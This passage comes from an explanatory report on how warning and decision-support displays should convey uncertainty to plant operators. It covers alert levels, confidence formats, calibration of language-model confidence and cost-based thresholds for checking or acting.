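*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared warnings with three, four and five levels in a study of 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five were not significantly better than four, and the researchers suggest four as the best number. Zirk and colleagues cite an older study in which four-level and eight-level systems both outperformed a binary alarm but did not differ significantly from each other.

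The best number for a plant also depends on what its operators can do. If the right response to amber and red warnings is the same, the threshold between them does not improve the decision. Suppose a leak costs *L* if untreated, isolating the equipment costs *C*, and a conclusive check costs *K* and finishes in time. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the expected costs are:

- do nothing: *p* × *L*
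- check, then isolate if there is a leak: *K* + *p* × *C*
- isolate immediately: *C*

Checking is cheaper than doing nothing when *p* is above *K* / (*L* − *C*), and cheaper than isolating immediately when *p* is below 1 − *K* / *C*. In the compressor example, where a leak costs $250,000 and isolation costs $50,000, a plant with a $10,000 check would need three levels: no warning when *p* is below 5%, "check" from 5% to 80%, and "isolate" above 80%.

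These percentages are probabilities at the threshold itself, whereas a level's predictive value is an average over all the scores in it. If the process upset had the same costs, the rule would give about 37 "isolate" warnings in 20,000 hours, of which 35 would be true. It would also give about 230 "check" warnings, of which 47 (about 21%) would be true. The other 18 upsets would produce no warning, because the plant would save less by catching them than it would spend on checking all the false warnings at those scores.

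If a check costs $2,000, checking is the best choice at probabilities between 1% and 96%, so the middle level covers almost the whole range. The plant then gains more from organising quick checks than from adding warning levels. If an untreated event could kill someone, *L* is much higher and the lower threshold should fall. A fourth level makes sense if operators have another distinct response, such as reducing the pressure while they investigate.

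### What the weakest warning should ask for

In the container experiments without cross-checks, participants could respond to the weakest light only by repairing the container, as they would for a red one, so it is not surprising that they ignored most of the weakest alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants answered only 31% of amber alerts, the weakest in their system, when repair was the only option, but they checked 92% when cross-checks were available. The weakest warning should therefore specify a check for the operator to make, as in "Weak sign of a leak at the compressor seal. Take a reading with the portable detector by 15:00."

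Operators may still ignore such requests if they get too many. About 29% of those amber alerts were true, compared with 1.5% in the upset example, and the check only required counting marks in a picture. When participants in an earlier experiment had a third task, most stopped checking alarms that were true 10% of the time. At the compressor's costs, a warning with a 1.5% chance of being true justifies a conclusive check costing up to about $3,000, so a short walk with a portable detector is worthwhile. But an operator has no time for the walk during an upset, so the request should go to a field technician.

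Software can do some of the checking before it alerts anyone. When a score enters the yellow range, the system could read the relevant detectors more often for a few minutes, start a self-test or compare the flow meters. It would then show a yellow warning only if the new data did not explain the high score. The warning could appear in a list without a sound, as long as someone has to record the result of each check. If the score rises into the red range before a check is finished, the red warning should appear immediately.

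If engineers cannot name a check worth doing at the weakest warning level, they should raise the lowest threshold and remove that level from the operator's display. The software can still store the scores so engineers can later count how many real events began with a weak signal.

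## Showing confidence in numbers, words and pictures

A red or amber light stands for a range of likelihoods. A display can be more precise if it adds a percentage, an interval or a shaded map. Before choosing a format, engineers have to decide what the figure should measure, because several percentages can describe the same warning system.

### Which figure to show

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested three such figures with 60 students at the University of Michigan. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle at the centre of a screen while an automated detector searched photographs from simulated drones for a person. When the detector sounded an alert, students could report a threat immediately or switch to the photographs to look for themselves, which hid the circle.

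A person appeared in 15 of every 50 trials, and each student worked with a weaker and a stronger detector. Over 50 trials, the weaker one gave 13 true alerts and 11 false ones. It was silent in the other 26 trials and wrong in 2 of them. Each group of students learned a different figure about the detectors. The results for the weaker one were as follows:

| Figure shown | Value | Silent trials left unchecked | Average score (out of 15) |
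|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts right, 92% of silences right | 84% | 11.0 |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |

The overall accuracy of 74% combines alerts and silences. A student who applies it to silences expects the detector to have missed a person in about one silent trial in four, when the true figure is one in 13. The 74% is also too high for alerts, only 54% of which were true. Students can see from the two predictive values that they need to check alerts but can usually trust silences. Those who saw these values left many more silences unchecked than the overall-accuracy group did. They also accepted fewer alerts without looking (18%, compared with 32%), but that difference was not significant.

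The scoring rules made this a sensible way to divide their attention. They lost up to five points for a wrong decision, so looking at the photographs gained them at most 0.4 points on average in a trial without an alert, but up to 2.3 after an alert.

Students shown the hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of safe trials in which the detector stayed silent) scored significantly lower across both detectors than the other two groups, whose scores were similar. To work out how likely an alert was to be true, they also needed the base rate, which the researchers had not given them. All three groups detected threats about equally well, so which numbers they saw mainly affected how well they steered.

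Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal share of silences to leave unchecked, because 92% of silences were correct. This is another example of probability matching. It would be better to check every silence or none, depending on how burdensome a check is.

The choice of figure matters more when danger is rare. The system in the process-upset example is 95% accurate overall, but only 9% of its warnings are true. An operator who saw "95%" next to a warning would expect an upset that probably isn't there.

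A percentage also has to refer to a specific event. *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden with the automation company ABB, presents a display that forecasts the brightness of paper pulp during bleaching. The display gave one forecast 42% confidence. Most of the four mill operators who tried it took this to mean the probability that the forecast would match the outcome, but one pointed out that the number means little without context.

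A brightness forecast almost never matches the true value exactly, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. Suppose the forecast is 70 points, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1.8. The chance that the true brightness is within one point of the forecast is 42%. If the mill accepts any pulp between 68 and 74, the chance that this batch is acceptable is 85%, and that is the figure the operator needs. A leak warning should likewise specify the event it predicts, such as "gas above 4% at detector 3 within 10 minutes".

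### What each format conveys

Once engineers have chosen the quantity, they can present it in several ways:

| Format | Example | What it conveys | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Leak probability 30%" | An exact likelihood | The figure is as reliable as it is precise |
| Frequency | "30 of 100 similar warnings were leaks" | The likelihood and the cases behind it | All 100 warnings came from this compressor |
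| Word | "Leak possible" | A rough likelihood | People attach different numbers to the same word |
| Bar | A bar filled to 30% | How several options compare | The bar shows the amount of gas |
| Interval | "Gas 2% to 6%" | The range of likely values | Values outside the range are impossible |
| Confidence map | A site plan that fades where evidence is weak | Where the estimate is unreliable | Faded areas have clean air |

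Researchers disagree about whether frequencies are easier to understand than percentages. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people reasoned more accurately with frequencies, while Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, consider the evidence inconclusive. Frequencies probably help most when people have to combine a hit rate with a base rate themselves. If the software has already calculated the predictive value, people have fewer chances to make a mistake. A frequency can still show how many cases an estimate is based on, whereas "3 of 10" and "300 of 1,000" are both 30% when written as percentages.

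Words are quick to read but imprecise. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a test that presented probabilities to intelligence analysts in words and in visual form. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in likelihood when they read words, but their judgements were inconsistent in every format. A plant can reduce the ambiguity by printing a range next to each word, as in "possible (20–40%)".

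The position of a graphic may matter as much as its shape. Du and colleagues summarize a 2011 experiment in which people used an imperfect aid to distinguish friendly from hostile soldiers. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer with the likelihood than when the two appeared separately. A random mesh pattern also worked better than a pie chart.

A map that shows only the estimated concentration can make a spot far from any sensor look clean, as in the earlier example with one gas detector. Fading the colour there could make matters worse if pale colours also stand for low concentrations. Hatching the area and labelling it "no detector nearby" would be safer.

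### Numbers or traffic lights

At RWTH Aachen University, Markus and colleagues asked 104 people to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, a simulated AI ranked eight prepared replies. One group saw a score between 0 and 1 beside the replies, and the other saw traffic-light symbols. Participants knew that the top reply was right 80% of the time. It was wrong for two emails. In both cases, the correct reply ranked second, and the top reply had a yellow light or a score below 0.80.

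Overall, participants chose the correct reply 91% of the time with lights and 92% with numbers. On the two emails that the AI got wrong, each format did better once:

| Scores of top two replies | Lights of top two replies | Correct with lights | Correct with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 88% | 66% |

In the first case, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the correct reply. In the second, both lights were yellow, so participants had to compare the replies themselves, whereas with numbers, one reply still scored higher.

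These explanations are plausible, but each rests on one email. The groups also differed on a third email, for which the researchers have no explanation. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of emails tested. Perceived workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment illustrates a risk of using colours to compare diagnoses. If a plant's software gave calibrated scores of 0.50 to "worn seal" and 0.24 to "sticking valve", a red light beside the valve could discourage the crew from checking it, even though the valve would be the cause about a quarter of the time.

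### Naming the kind of uncertainty

A display could also indicate whether its uncertainty comes from random variation or from gaps in the model's knowledge. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested the effect of such labels in two experiments with 80 people each. Participants estimated the price of a house, saw an interval from a simulated AI and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the middle of the interval:

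weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's midpoint − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a midpoint of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the AI's uncertainty was "data uncertainty", meaning random variation, and the other half that it was "knowledge uncertainty". Both groups relied on the AI less as its interval widened, and the label made no significant difference. Reliance seemed to fall faster with knowledge uncertainty, but this may have been chance (*p* = 0.08).

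In the second experiment, one group saw only the interval, while the other also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the groups, at 0.48 without this breakdown and 0.45 with it. Among people who saw the breakdown, the average fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and the two kinds had similar effects. These people also seemed to reject the advice more often when either kind was high, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and was only borderline for knowledge uncertainty.

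Participants had little reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. In the first experiment, the AI's midpoint was wrong by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty under either label, and participants could respond only by revising a price. An operator, by contrast, can ask an experienced colleague if told that the model has few similar cases, or prepare for both possibilities if told that the outcome is largely random. The experiments did not test such choices, or whether the labels led to better estimates.

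The labels for the two kinds of uncertainty may also be wrong. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of the two contradict each other. The ensemble that smoothed out a bend in the true curve also attributed its error to the wrong kind. "Only four bearings of this make in the records" is easier to check than "high knowledge uncertainty", and it gives the maintenance crew an idea of what to do.

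In both experiments, the interval itself had a much clearer effect. People changed their estimates less when their first guess was already inside it. A wide interval is more likely to include the guess, so an uncertain forecast can seem to confirm what someone already believes. An operator who expects clean air might see "gas 0% to 8%" and feel reassured, although half of that range is above the 4% limit. Showing the chance of exceeding the limit next to the interval would make this harder to overlook.

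### How much to explain

Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnoses with no, moderate or detailed information about uncertainty. Moderate and detailed information both gave participants a more accurate picture of the AI and improved their mental workload, which helped them rely on the AI more appropriately.

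Jaki and colleagues favour moderate detail. They found that the most detailed version did not make the AI seem more transparent. However, perceived transparency did not explain how appropriately people relied on the AI, so the case for giving some information is stronger than the case for stopping at a moderate amount.

More detailed explanations helped people diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026). Participants worked with an AI assistant called Daphne, which gave only qualitative likelihoods in one session and numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications in the other. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. Because the numbers and justifications appeared together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

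A display can be brief for clear cases and still provide detail for uncertain ones. Holstein and colleagues suggest showing general information about uncertainty first and letting people open the specific sources when they need them.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people and reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example "No warning if seal pressure were above 4.2 bar".

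Ljungberg and Kjellberg interviewed six operators at the Braviken paper mill in Sweden and observed another at a different plant. The operators wanted to know which measurements a forecast used and how certain it was, and most also wanted to know how often it had been right. One said their plant had removed an earlier forecasting system because its predictions were inaccurate.

The four operators who tried the prototype particularly valued its record of past forecasts and outcomes. An operator in the earlier interviews had warned that such a record could create a false sense of security because conditions keep changing. The researchers therefore recommend showing only forecasts made under similar conditions. This makes the record more relevant but shorter. If 8 of 10 comparable forecasts were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 44% to 97%, so the display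 should give the count as well as the percentage.

The prototype also let operators change an input, such as the volume of pulp, and see how the forecast changed, which they found helpful for understanding the model. However, the plant may not behave as the model predicts, especially if someone enters values outside the training data.

Most operators correctly read a blurred band around the forecast line as its margin of error, but one did not understand the colours. The same operator said he would find it hard to trust any forecast because the mill rarely calibrates its sensors. The thesis recorded only the opinions of a very small group, so it cannot show whether the display would improve decisions.

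### Assistants built on language models

When an assistant built on a language model describes a fault in ordinary sentences, its wording also conveys confidence. "The seal is worn" sounds more certain than "the seal may be worn", but the difference may only reflect the writing style the model learned. Dreslin and Baweja cite research showing that people respond differently to "I am certain" and "It is uncertain", depending on the speaker's expertise.

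Little is known about how such wording affects decisions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2023 and mid-2025. Only three varied how confident the AI appeared, including one that compared answers beginning "I'm not sure, but…" with answers beginning "The answer is…". In 24 of the 33, researchers measured trust only by asking people about it.

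The simplest way for engineers to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. However, the model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its answer, and answers it labels "90%" are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

Another way to estimate the model's confidence is to use the probability it assigned to each word, but this partly measures how predictable the wording was. If the model could equally well have written "worn seal" or "damaged seal", each phrase has a lower probability, even though the diagnosis is the same. Engineers can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the same diagnosis appears. Like agreement within an ensemble, this does not reveal a mistake that all the answers share.

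In an experiment that Holstein and colleagues summarize, highlighting the parts of AI-written code that were likely to be wrong made programmers more efficient, but highlighting based on the model's uncertainty while generating the code did not help.

A plant can replace the assistant's own confidence figure with one based on results. If technicians found a worn seal in 30 of the 50 cases where the assistant reported 90% confidence, the display should show 60% for such cases.

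The assistant should also show the readings behind its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants used the stated sources of uncertainty to judge when to trust the system less. Participants who used the underlying evidence more felt less reliant on the AI, while those who used its explanations more felt more reliant on it. These correlations were small and do not establish causation, but they are a reason to give operators the data along with any fluent explanation.

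### Why some displays help and others do not

Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams*, asked 286 people to name the subjects of 24 photographs. Suggestions from an AI raised the share of exact answers from 25% to between 46% and 50%, but a bar showing the AI's confidence from 0% to 100% made no significant difference. In contrast, uncertainty information improved performance in all three experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023). Results from other experiments are also mixed:

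| Information shown | Result | Summarized by |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's uncertainty | Less reliance and better performance | Holstein and colleagues |
| A confidence score for each prediction | Better-calibrated trust, but no significant gain in performance | Holstein and colleagues |
| The predictive value of an aid for identifying soldiers | Improved trust and reliance | Du and colleagues |
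| The approximate hit rate of a monitoring aid | No clear benefit | Du and colleagues |
| Rings showing the likelihood of a sonar target | No improvement in telling targets from noise | Du and colleagues |

Some of these differences probably depend on whether people have information that the model lacks. Suppose a model has high confidence in half of its fault diagnoses, of which 90% are correct, and low confidence in the other half, of which 60% are correct. An operator who always follows the model is right 75% of the time. If the operator's own judgment is also right 75% of the time, including when the model's confidence is low, accepting the high-confidence diagnoses and judging the rest personally raises accuracy to 82.5%.

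But if the operator also struggles with the cases that are hard for the model, and gets only 55% of them right, the same strategy is right 72.5% of the time. The operator would then do better to ignore the confidence figure and always follow the model. In the photograph experiment, people could see whether a suggested name fitted the picture, so the bar may have added little.

The accuracy of confidence values also matters. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* used the correct answers to help calibrate its values, but a plant does not have those answers when a warning appears. The paper's results show what good confidence information can achieve, but less accurate values could help much less.

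Time pressure limits how much information about uncertainty people can use. Markus and colleagues cite research in which people had to slow down to process it. Slowing down can improve a decision when there is time, but the power grid operator in the earlier example had only three minutes for cross-checks. The students in the Michigan experiment had 10 seconds per trial, but their figures stayed the same for 50 trials, so they could form a simple habit, such as checking when there was an alert and not checking when there was none. In emergencies, a rule that operators have practised may work better than a new percentage to interpret each time.

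People also need a realistic view of their own ability. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes how strongly the results of working with an AI depend on whether people's self-confidence is justified. An overconfident operator may dismiss a warning even when its stated probability is accurate.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people judge when to be confident. Digital Health Insights reports on a study in which physicians received explanations written by a language model. The explanations did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right.

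A beginner has less experience to check the AI's answer against. One operator who tried the bleaching display had little experience of the process and said he would have to rely on the system. Showing such an operator that confidence is low is of little use unless the display also suggests what to do, for example "Forecast uncertain: ask the shift leader before starting to bleach".

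## Matching the warning to the strength of the evidence

An operator who sees "evidence: weak" beside a leak warning could wait in case the warning is false, or isolate the equipment in case the leak is worse than estimated. Engineers disagree about which to recommend. PortGuard-AIS, a warning system for ship collisions, limits its alerts when its data are poor, whereas the developers of the hydrogen forecaster advise operators to act when a forecast is uncertain. The better choice depends mainly on what the action costs, whether there is time to check the warning, and what other protection the plant has. To weigh these factors, the operator needs a display that shows the likelihood of danger separately from the strength of the evidence.

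### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already have scales for expressing uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". These levels are not probabilities, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%. A report's authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the degree of agreement as low, medium or high, and confidence rises with both.

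US intelligence analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Its likelihood terms look much like the IPCC's but cover different ranges:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
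|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance of a leak "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when there is enough information to give one. They cite evidence that readers may interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so "unlikely" could suggest a different probability for an explosion than for a worn seal.

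Under the IPCC's rules, authors should give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should describe both without giving a probability or a confidence level. They must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. Plant software breaks this last rule if it displays 50% because it has no useful data.

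Authors should also rate the certainty of a cause separately from the certainty of its effect. The hydrogen forecaster could follow this rule because it estimates the leak rate before forecasting how the gas will spread. An operator might see "Leak rate uncertain: few examples this large" followed by "At the estimated leak rate, gas will probably exceed 4% at the door within two minutes."

Under ODNI's rules, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader could, for example, take "low confidence that a leak is likely" to mean that a leak is unlikely. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which new observations would change it. A plant's message in this style might read, "The probability of a leak is 5%. The evidence is weak because only one of four detectors is working. A portable reading at the seal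 would settle whether there is a leak."

The confidence levels need definitions too. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), the directive's 2007 version required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Agencies then used the term inconsistently, and the difference between confidence and likelihood remained unclear. The 2015 version lists what confidence can depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define "high" or "low".

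Engineers at a plant can set specific limits for strong and weak evidence because they can count the evidence they have. They might call it strong if every relevant detector passed its last test and the records contain at least 100 similar episodes, and weak if a relevant detector is missing or the records contain fewer than 20 similar episodes. These limits are arbitrary, but two engineers who apply them to the same warning will choose the same level.

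The IPCC's rules do not fully suit a control room. Climate scientists can decline to give a probability, but an operator who receives none still has to decide whether to keep the plant running.

### Whether readers keep the two apart

There is little direct evidence on whether operators would keep likelihood and evidence strength separate. Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts about how they interpret an AI's uncertainty, but had not yet done so when they published their review in July 2025. In the experiment they describe, intelligence analysts judged inconsistently even when they had only likelihoods to interpret.

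The house-price experiments by Holstein and colleagues come closer, since some participants saw separate levels for two kinds of uncertainty. But those participants could not investigate before answering, and evidence strength should help an operator decide whether to investigate.

Other studies in Dreslin and Baweja's review suggest that uncertainty information can direct people's attention. In one experiment, software marked cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for the competing answers. Experts then reviewed a larger share of the disputed cases, and how accurately they corrected the software depended on how relevant its arguments were. In another experiment, people lost less trust after an AI's mistakes if it had disclosed its uncertainty. Dreslin and Baweja conclude that people benefit most from learning why a system is uncertain.

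A leak display could keep the probability and the evidence separate by giving each its own labeled field. The two fields could still be adjacent, since people in the soldier-identification experiment did better with a combined display.

A plant could test such a display with four warnings that combine a 5% or 40% probability of a leak with weak or strong evidence. For each warning, operators would estimate the probability of a leak and say whether they would check before acting. If they understood the display, the strength of the evidence would affect their decision to check but not their estimate.

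### The probability at which to act

A probability alone does not tell the operator what to do. As before, *p* is the probability of the event, *L* the loss if nobody acts and *C* the cost of the protective action. If the action prevents the whole loss, it is cheaper than doing nothing when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

If the loss is $1,000,000 and the action costs $20,000, the operator should act whenever the probability of the loss is above 2%. At a probability of 5%, doing nothing costs $50,000 on average, compared with $20,000 for acting. Over 20 such warnings, acting every time would cost $400,000, while ignoring them all would lead to one $1,000,000 loss on average.

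The operator would be right to act even though 19 of the 20 warnings are false. Describing the probability in words can obscure this, because the IPCC calls a 5% chance "very unlikely" and US analysts call a chance at the 2% threshold "almost no chance". The display should therefore show the requested action on its own line, and engineers should base that action on the costs.

In this rule, *L* is the loss that the action avoids. If the operator acts so late that only 30% of the damage is avoidable, the threshold rises from 2% to 6.7%, so a 5% chance no longer justifies the cost.

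Weak evidence matters less when the estimate is far from the threshold. An estimate of 5% could be more than twice the true probability, and acting would still be right. The two errors also have very different costs. If the true probability is 1%, acting wastes $10,000 on average. If it is 20%, doing nothing costs $180,000 more on average than acting.

The rule assumes that engineers know the costs and can express them in the same units, and that the stated probabilities are right on average. It also assumes that the owner can treat a large loss as part of a long-run average. A small company that one accident would bankrupt cannot do this, and many people would object to treating deaths this way. Both are reasons to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

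### When to check first

A check can avoid most of the cost of false warnings, but the event may strike while someone is checking. Suppose a check costs *K* and shows for certain whether the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that a real event causes its full damage before the check is finished. The average cost of checking first is

*K* + *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × *L*]

The operator always pays for the check. If the danger is real, the operator then pays for the protective action if the check finishes in time, or suffers the loss if it does not. With a $1,000 check and the other figures as before, the average cost is

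$1,000 + 0.05 × [(1 − *q*) × $20,000 + *q* × $1,000,000] = $2,000 + $49,000 × *q*

If the event cannot strike during the check, checking first costs $2,000, a tenth of the cost of acting immediately. Checking remains cheaper until *q* reaches 18,000 / 49,000, or about 37%. The limit falls quickly as the probability of danger rises:

| Probability that the danger is real | Highest acceptable chance that a real event strikes during the check |
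|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 95% | 0% |

Engineers can convert this chance into a time limit. Suppose a real leak ignites after 20 minutes on average and has the same chance of igniting in each minute until it does. The chance that it ignites within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/20), which reaches 37% after about nine minutes. If the portable detector is 15 minutes away, the operator should act without waiting for it. When the danger has a fixed deadline, as with the overloaded power line, a check is safe if it leaves enough time for the remedy.

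Real checks are rarely conclusive. Suppose a portable detector finds 90% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without a leak. If no event can happen during the check, these errors raise the average cost of checking first from $2,000 to $7,850, mostly because of missed leaks. Checking first is still worthwhile, but the limit on *q* drops from 37% to 28%.

Some checks cannot change the decision. If the detector found only half of all leaks, a clean reading would reduce the probability of a leak from 5% to about 2.7%, which is still above the 2% threshold. The operator would have to act whatever the reading, so the check would waste time and money. If no available check could bring the probability below the threshold, the operator should act at once.

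The strength of the evidence does not determine whether a further check is useful. An estimate may be weak because a detector has burned out in a place nobody can reach, which leaves nothing to check. Another may be based on thousands of similar cases, yet a technician could still find out in a minute whether this particular seal is leaking. If a display only rates the evidence as weak or strong, the operator has to work out whether a check is worthwhile. The display should also show the best available check and how long it takes.

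### Limiting the alert when data are poor

Miller and Durlik (2026), in the *Journal of Marine Science and Engineering*, describe PortGuard-AIS, which estimates the risk of a ship collision separately from the quality of the data. When the data are poor, the system limits the alert level, asks for human verification, or withdraws its statement.

Collision warnings based on AIS broadcasts need this kind of safeguard. MundoMaritimo's *Uso excesivo del AIS podría aumentar el riesgo de colisiones* reports a warning from the insurer Gard that sensor faults and GPS interference can degrade AIS data, and that some vessels do not broadcast at all. Limiting the alert prevents an old or false position from setting off the most urgent warning. If the strongest alerts are usually right, crews have more reason to obey them immediately. A request for verification also gives the crew a useful task, such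 as tracking the other ship on radar.

But a limit on the alert level can hide a serious danger. Suppose the estimated chance of a collision is 50% and the costs are those in the example above. Asking the crew to verify first is then justified only if the chance that this leaves too little time to avoid a real collision is below about 2%. The limit should therefore depend on the time left as well as the data.

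Suppose two ships are on course to collide in 15 minutes, a radar check takes two minutes, and a turn must begin at least five minutes before the collision. The crew has time to verify the warning if they start the check at least seven minutes before the collision. If nobody has started it by then, the alert should rise to the level that the probability justifies, and the message should still mention the poor data.

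Applying the limit can also count the same weakness twice. If a larger sensor error has already lowered the estimated probability of danger, as in the earlier gas-detector example, reducing the alert again because the detector is poor would understate the danger.

In industrial plants, data may be missing because of the danger itself, as when a fire destroys a detector, or for a harmless reason such as a self-test. The software needs to identify the cause before it can determine whether to limit the alert.

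Withdrawing an estimate is better than displaying a number with no basis, but the display must not look the same as when there is no danger. A suitable message might be: "No collision estimate for this ship. Its last position is four minutes old. Use radar." Such a message would not have been enough in the collision near Subic Bay, because a system that received only AIS data could not have withdrawn an estimate for tankers whose signals were missing. The system would have needed to compare AIS with radar.

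Gard advises shipping companies to reinforce the duty to keep a lookout by all available means in their safety management systems, and advises captains to reinforce it in their standing instructions and night orders. A request to verify is more likely to work if it refers to a procedure the crew already follows every night.

### Acting when the forecast is uncertain

Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act when a hydrogen forecast is uncertain. They also suggest more conservative alarm thresholds where uncertainty is high, so that a poorly supported forecast would trigger an alarm sooner. A limit like the one in PortGuard-AIS would have the opposite effect.

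They argue that acting adds no risk, since the independent shutdown remains in place. Their proposed display recommends measures such as a slower transfer, water sprinklers or active ventilation when the forecast approaches the flammability limit. These measures are fairly cheap, and easy to reverse if the forecast is wrong.

The independent shutdown also protects the ship if the operator wrongly does nothing. Suppose it works in 99 of 100 leaks and costs $60,000 each time it stops a transfer, while a leak it fails to stop costs $1,000,000. Early action then avoids an average loss of

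0.99 × $60,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $69,400

The probability at which the operator should act depends on both this protection and the cost of the action:

| Action | Without independent shutdown | With independent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Start ventilation ($500) | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Stop the transfer ($20,000) | 2% | 29% |

The table assumes that either action prevents the whole loss. If ventilation worked only half the time, its thresholds would double but remain very low.

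At a leak probability of 5%, the operator should start ventilation whether or not there is an independent shutdown. Stopping the transfer is worthwhile only if there isn't one. Acting on uncertain forecasts is therefore good advice for cheap measures like ventilation, but an operator with an independent shutdown can wait for a more certain forecast before taking an expensive measure.

This conclusion depends on the shutdown still working. In the design by Flehmig and colleagues, the forecaster receives copies of readings from the shutdown system's sensors. The forecaster cannot disable the shutdown, but a sensor fault could affect both. One failed sensor may not matter much, because the others can still trigger the shutdown. But suppose several have drifted for the same reason, and the chance that the shutdown fails rises from 1% to 50%. Early action would then avoid an average loss of $530,000.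 The threshold for stopping the transfer would fall from 29% to about 4%, so a 5% chance of a leak would justify stopping.

The source of the uncertainty can therefore reverse the decision. If the forecast is uncertain because the model's training data contains few similar leaks, the independent shutdown is unaffected and the operator can keep the higher threshold, but the operator should be more cautious if the cause is a fault in shared sensors. An operator who saw only a "low confidence" label could not distinguish these cases.

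Acting on uncertain evidence is most dangerous when the protective action can cause serious harm. Dreslin and Baweja describe how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the crew detected an approaching aircraft. Officers reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack, but its transponder identified it as a commercial flight. The crew fired two missiles, believing they were defending the ship against a fighter.

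When false and justified actions have different costs, the threshold needs another formula. If *F* is the harm from acting on a false warning and *B* is the net benefit of acting on a true one, acting is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

If the two are equal, the probability must exceed 50%. Industrial decisions are seldom this stark, but disconnecting a power line can overload others, and a sharp turn can put a ship in the path of a third vessel. In such cases, acting when uncertain is not clearly the cautious choice.

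The operator can often take a cheap measure while checking the warning. In the original example without an independent shutdown, if a real event has a 50% chance of striking during the check, checking first costs $26,500 on average, more than the $20,000 for stopping immediately. If $500 of ventilation halves that chance to 25%, ventilating while checking costs $14,750 on average and becomes the cheapest option. Engineers should therefore look for measures that reduce the risk during a check, as well as for better estimates.

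These calculations don't help if the probability is meaningless, as can happen in unfamiliar conditions. Flehmig and colleagues recommend rejecting forecasts outside the system's competence and returning to manual supervision for leaks above 1 gram per second. Manual supervision also needs a rule. For example, the transfer could continue at a reduced rate while someone takes a portable reading every five minutes, and stop if they miss one.

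### From source of uncertainty to message

Every request for a check should include a deadline and what to do if nobody meets it. If the estimated probability is above the action threshold, the operator should take the protective action at the deadline. If it is below, the plant can keep running while the check remains open. When several problems affect the same warning, the display should first show the one whose check is most likely to change the decision, because an operator cannot carry out all the checks at once.

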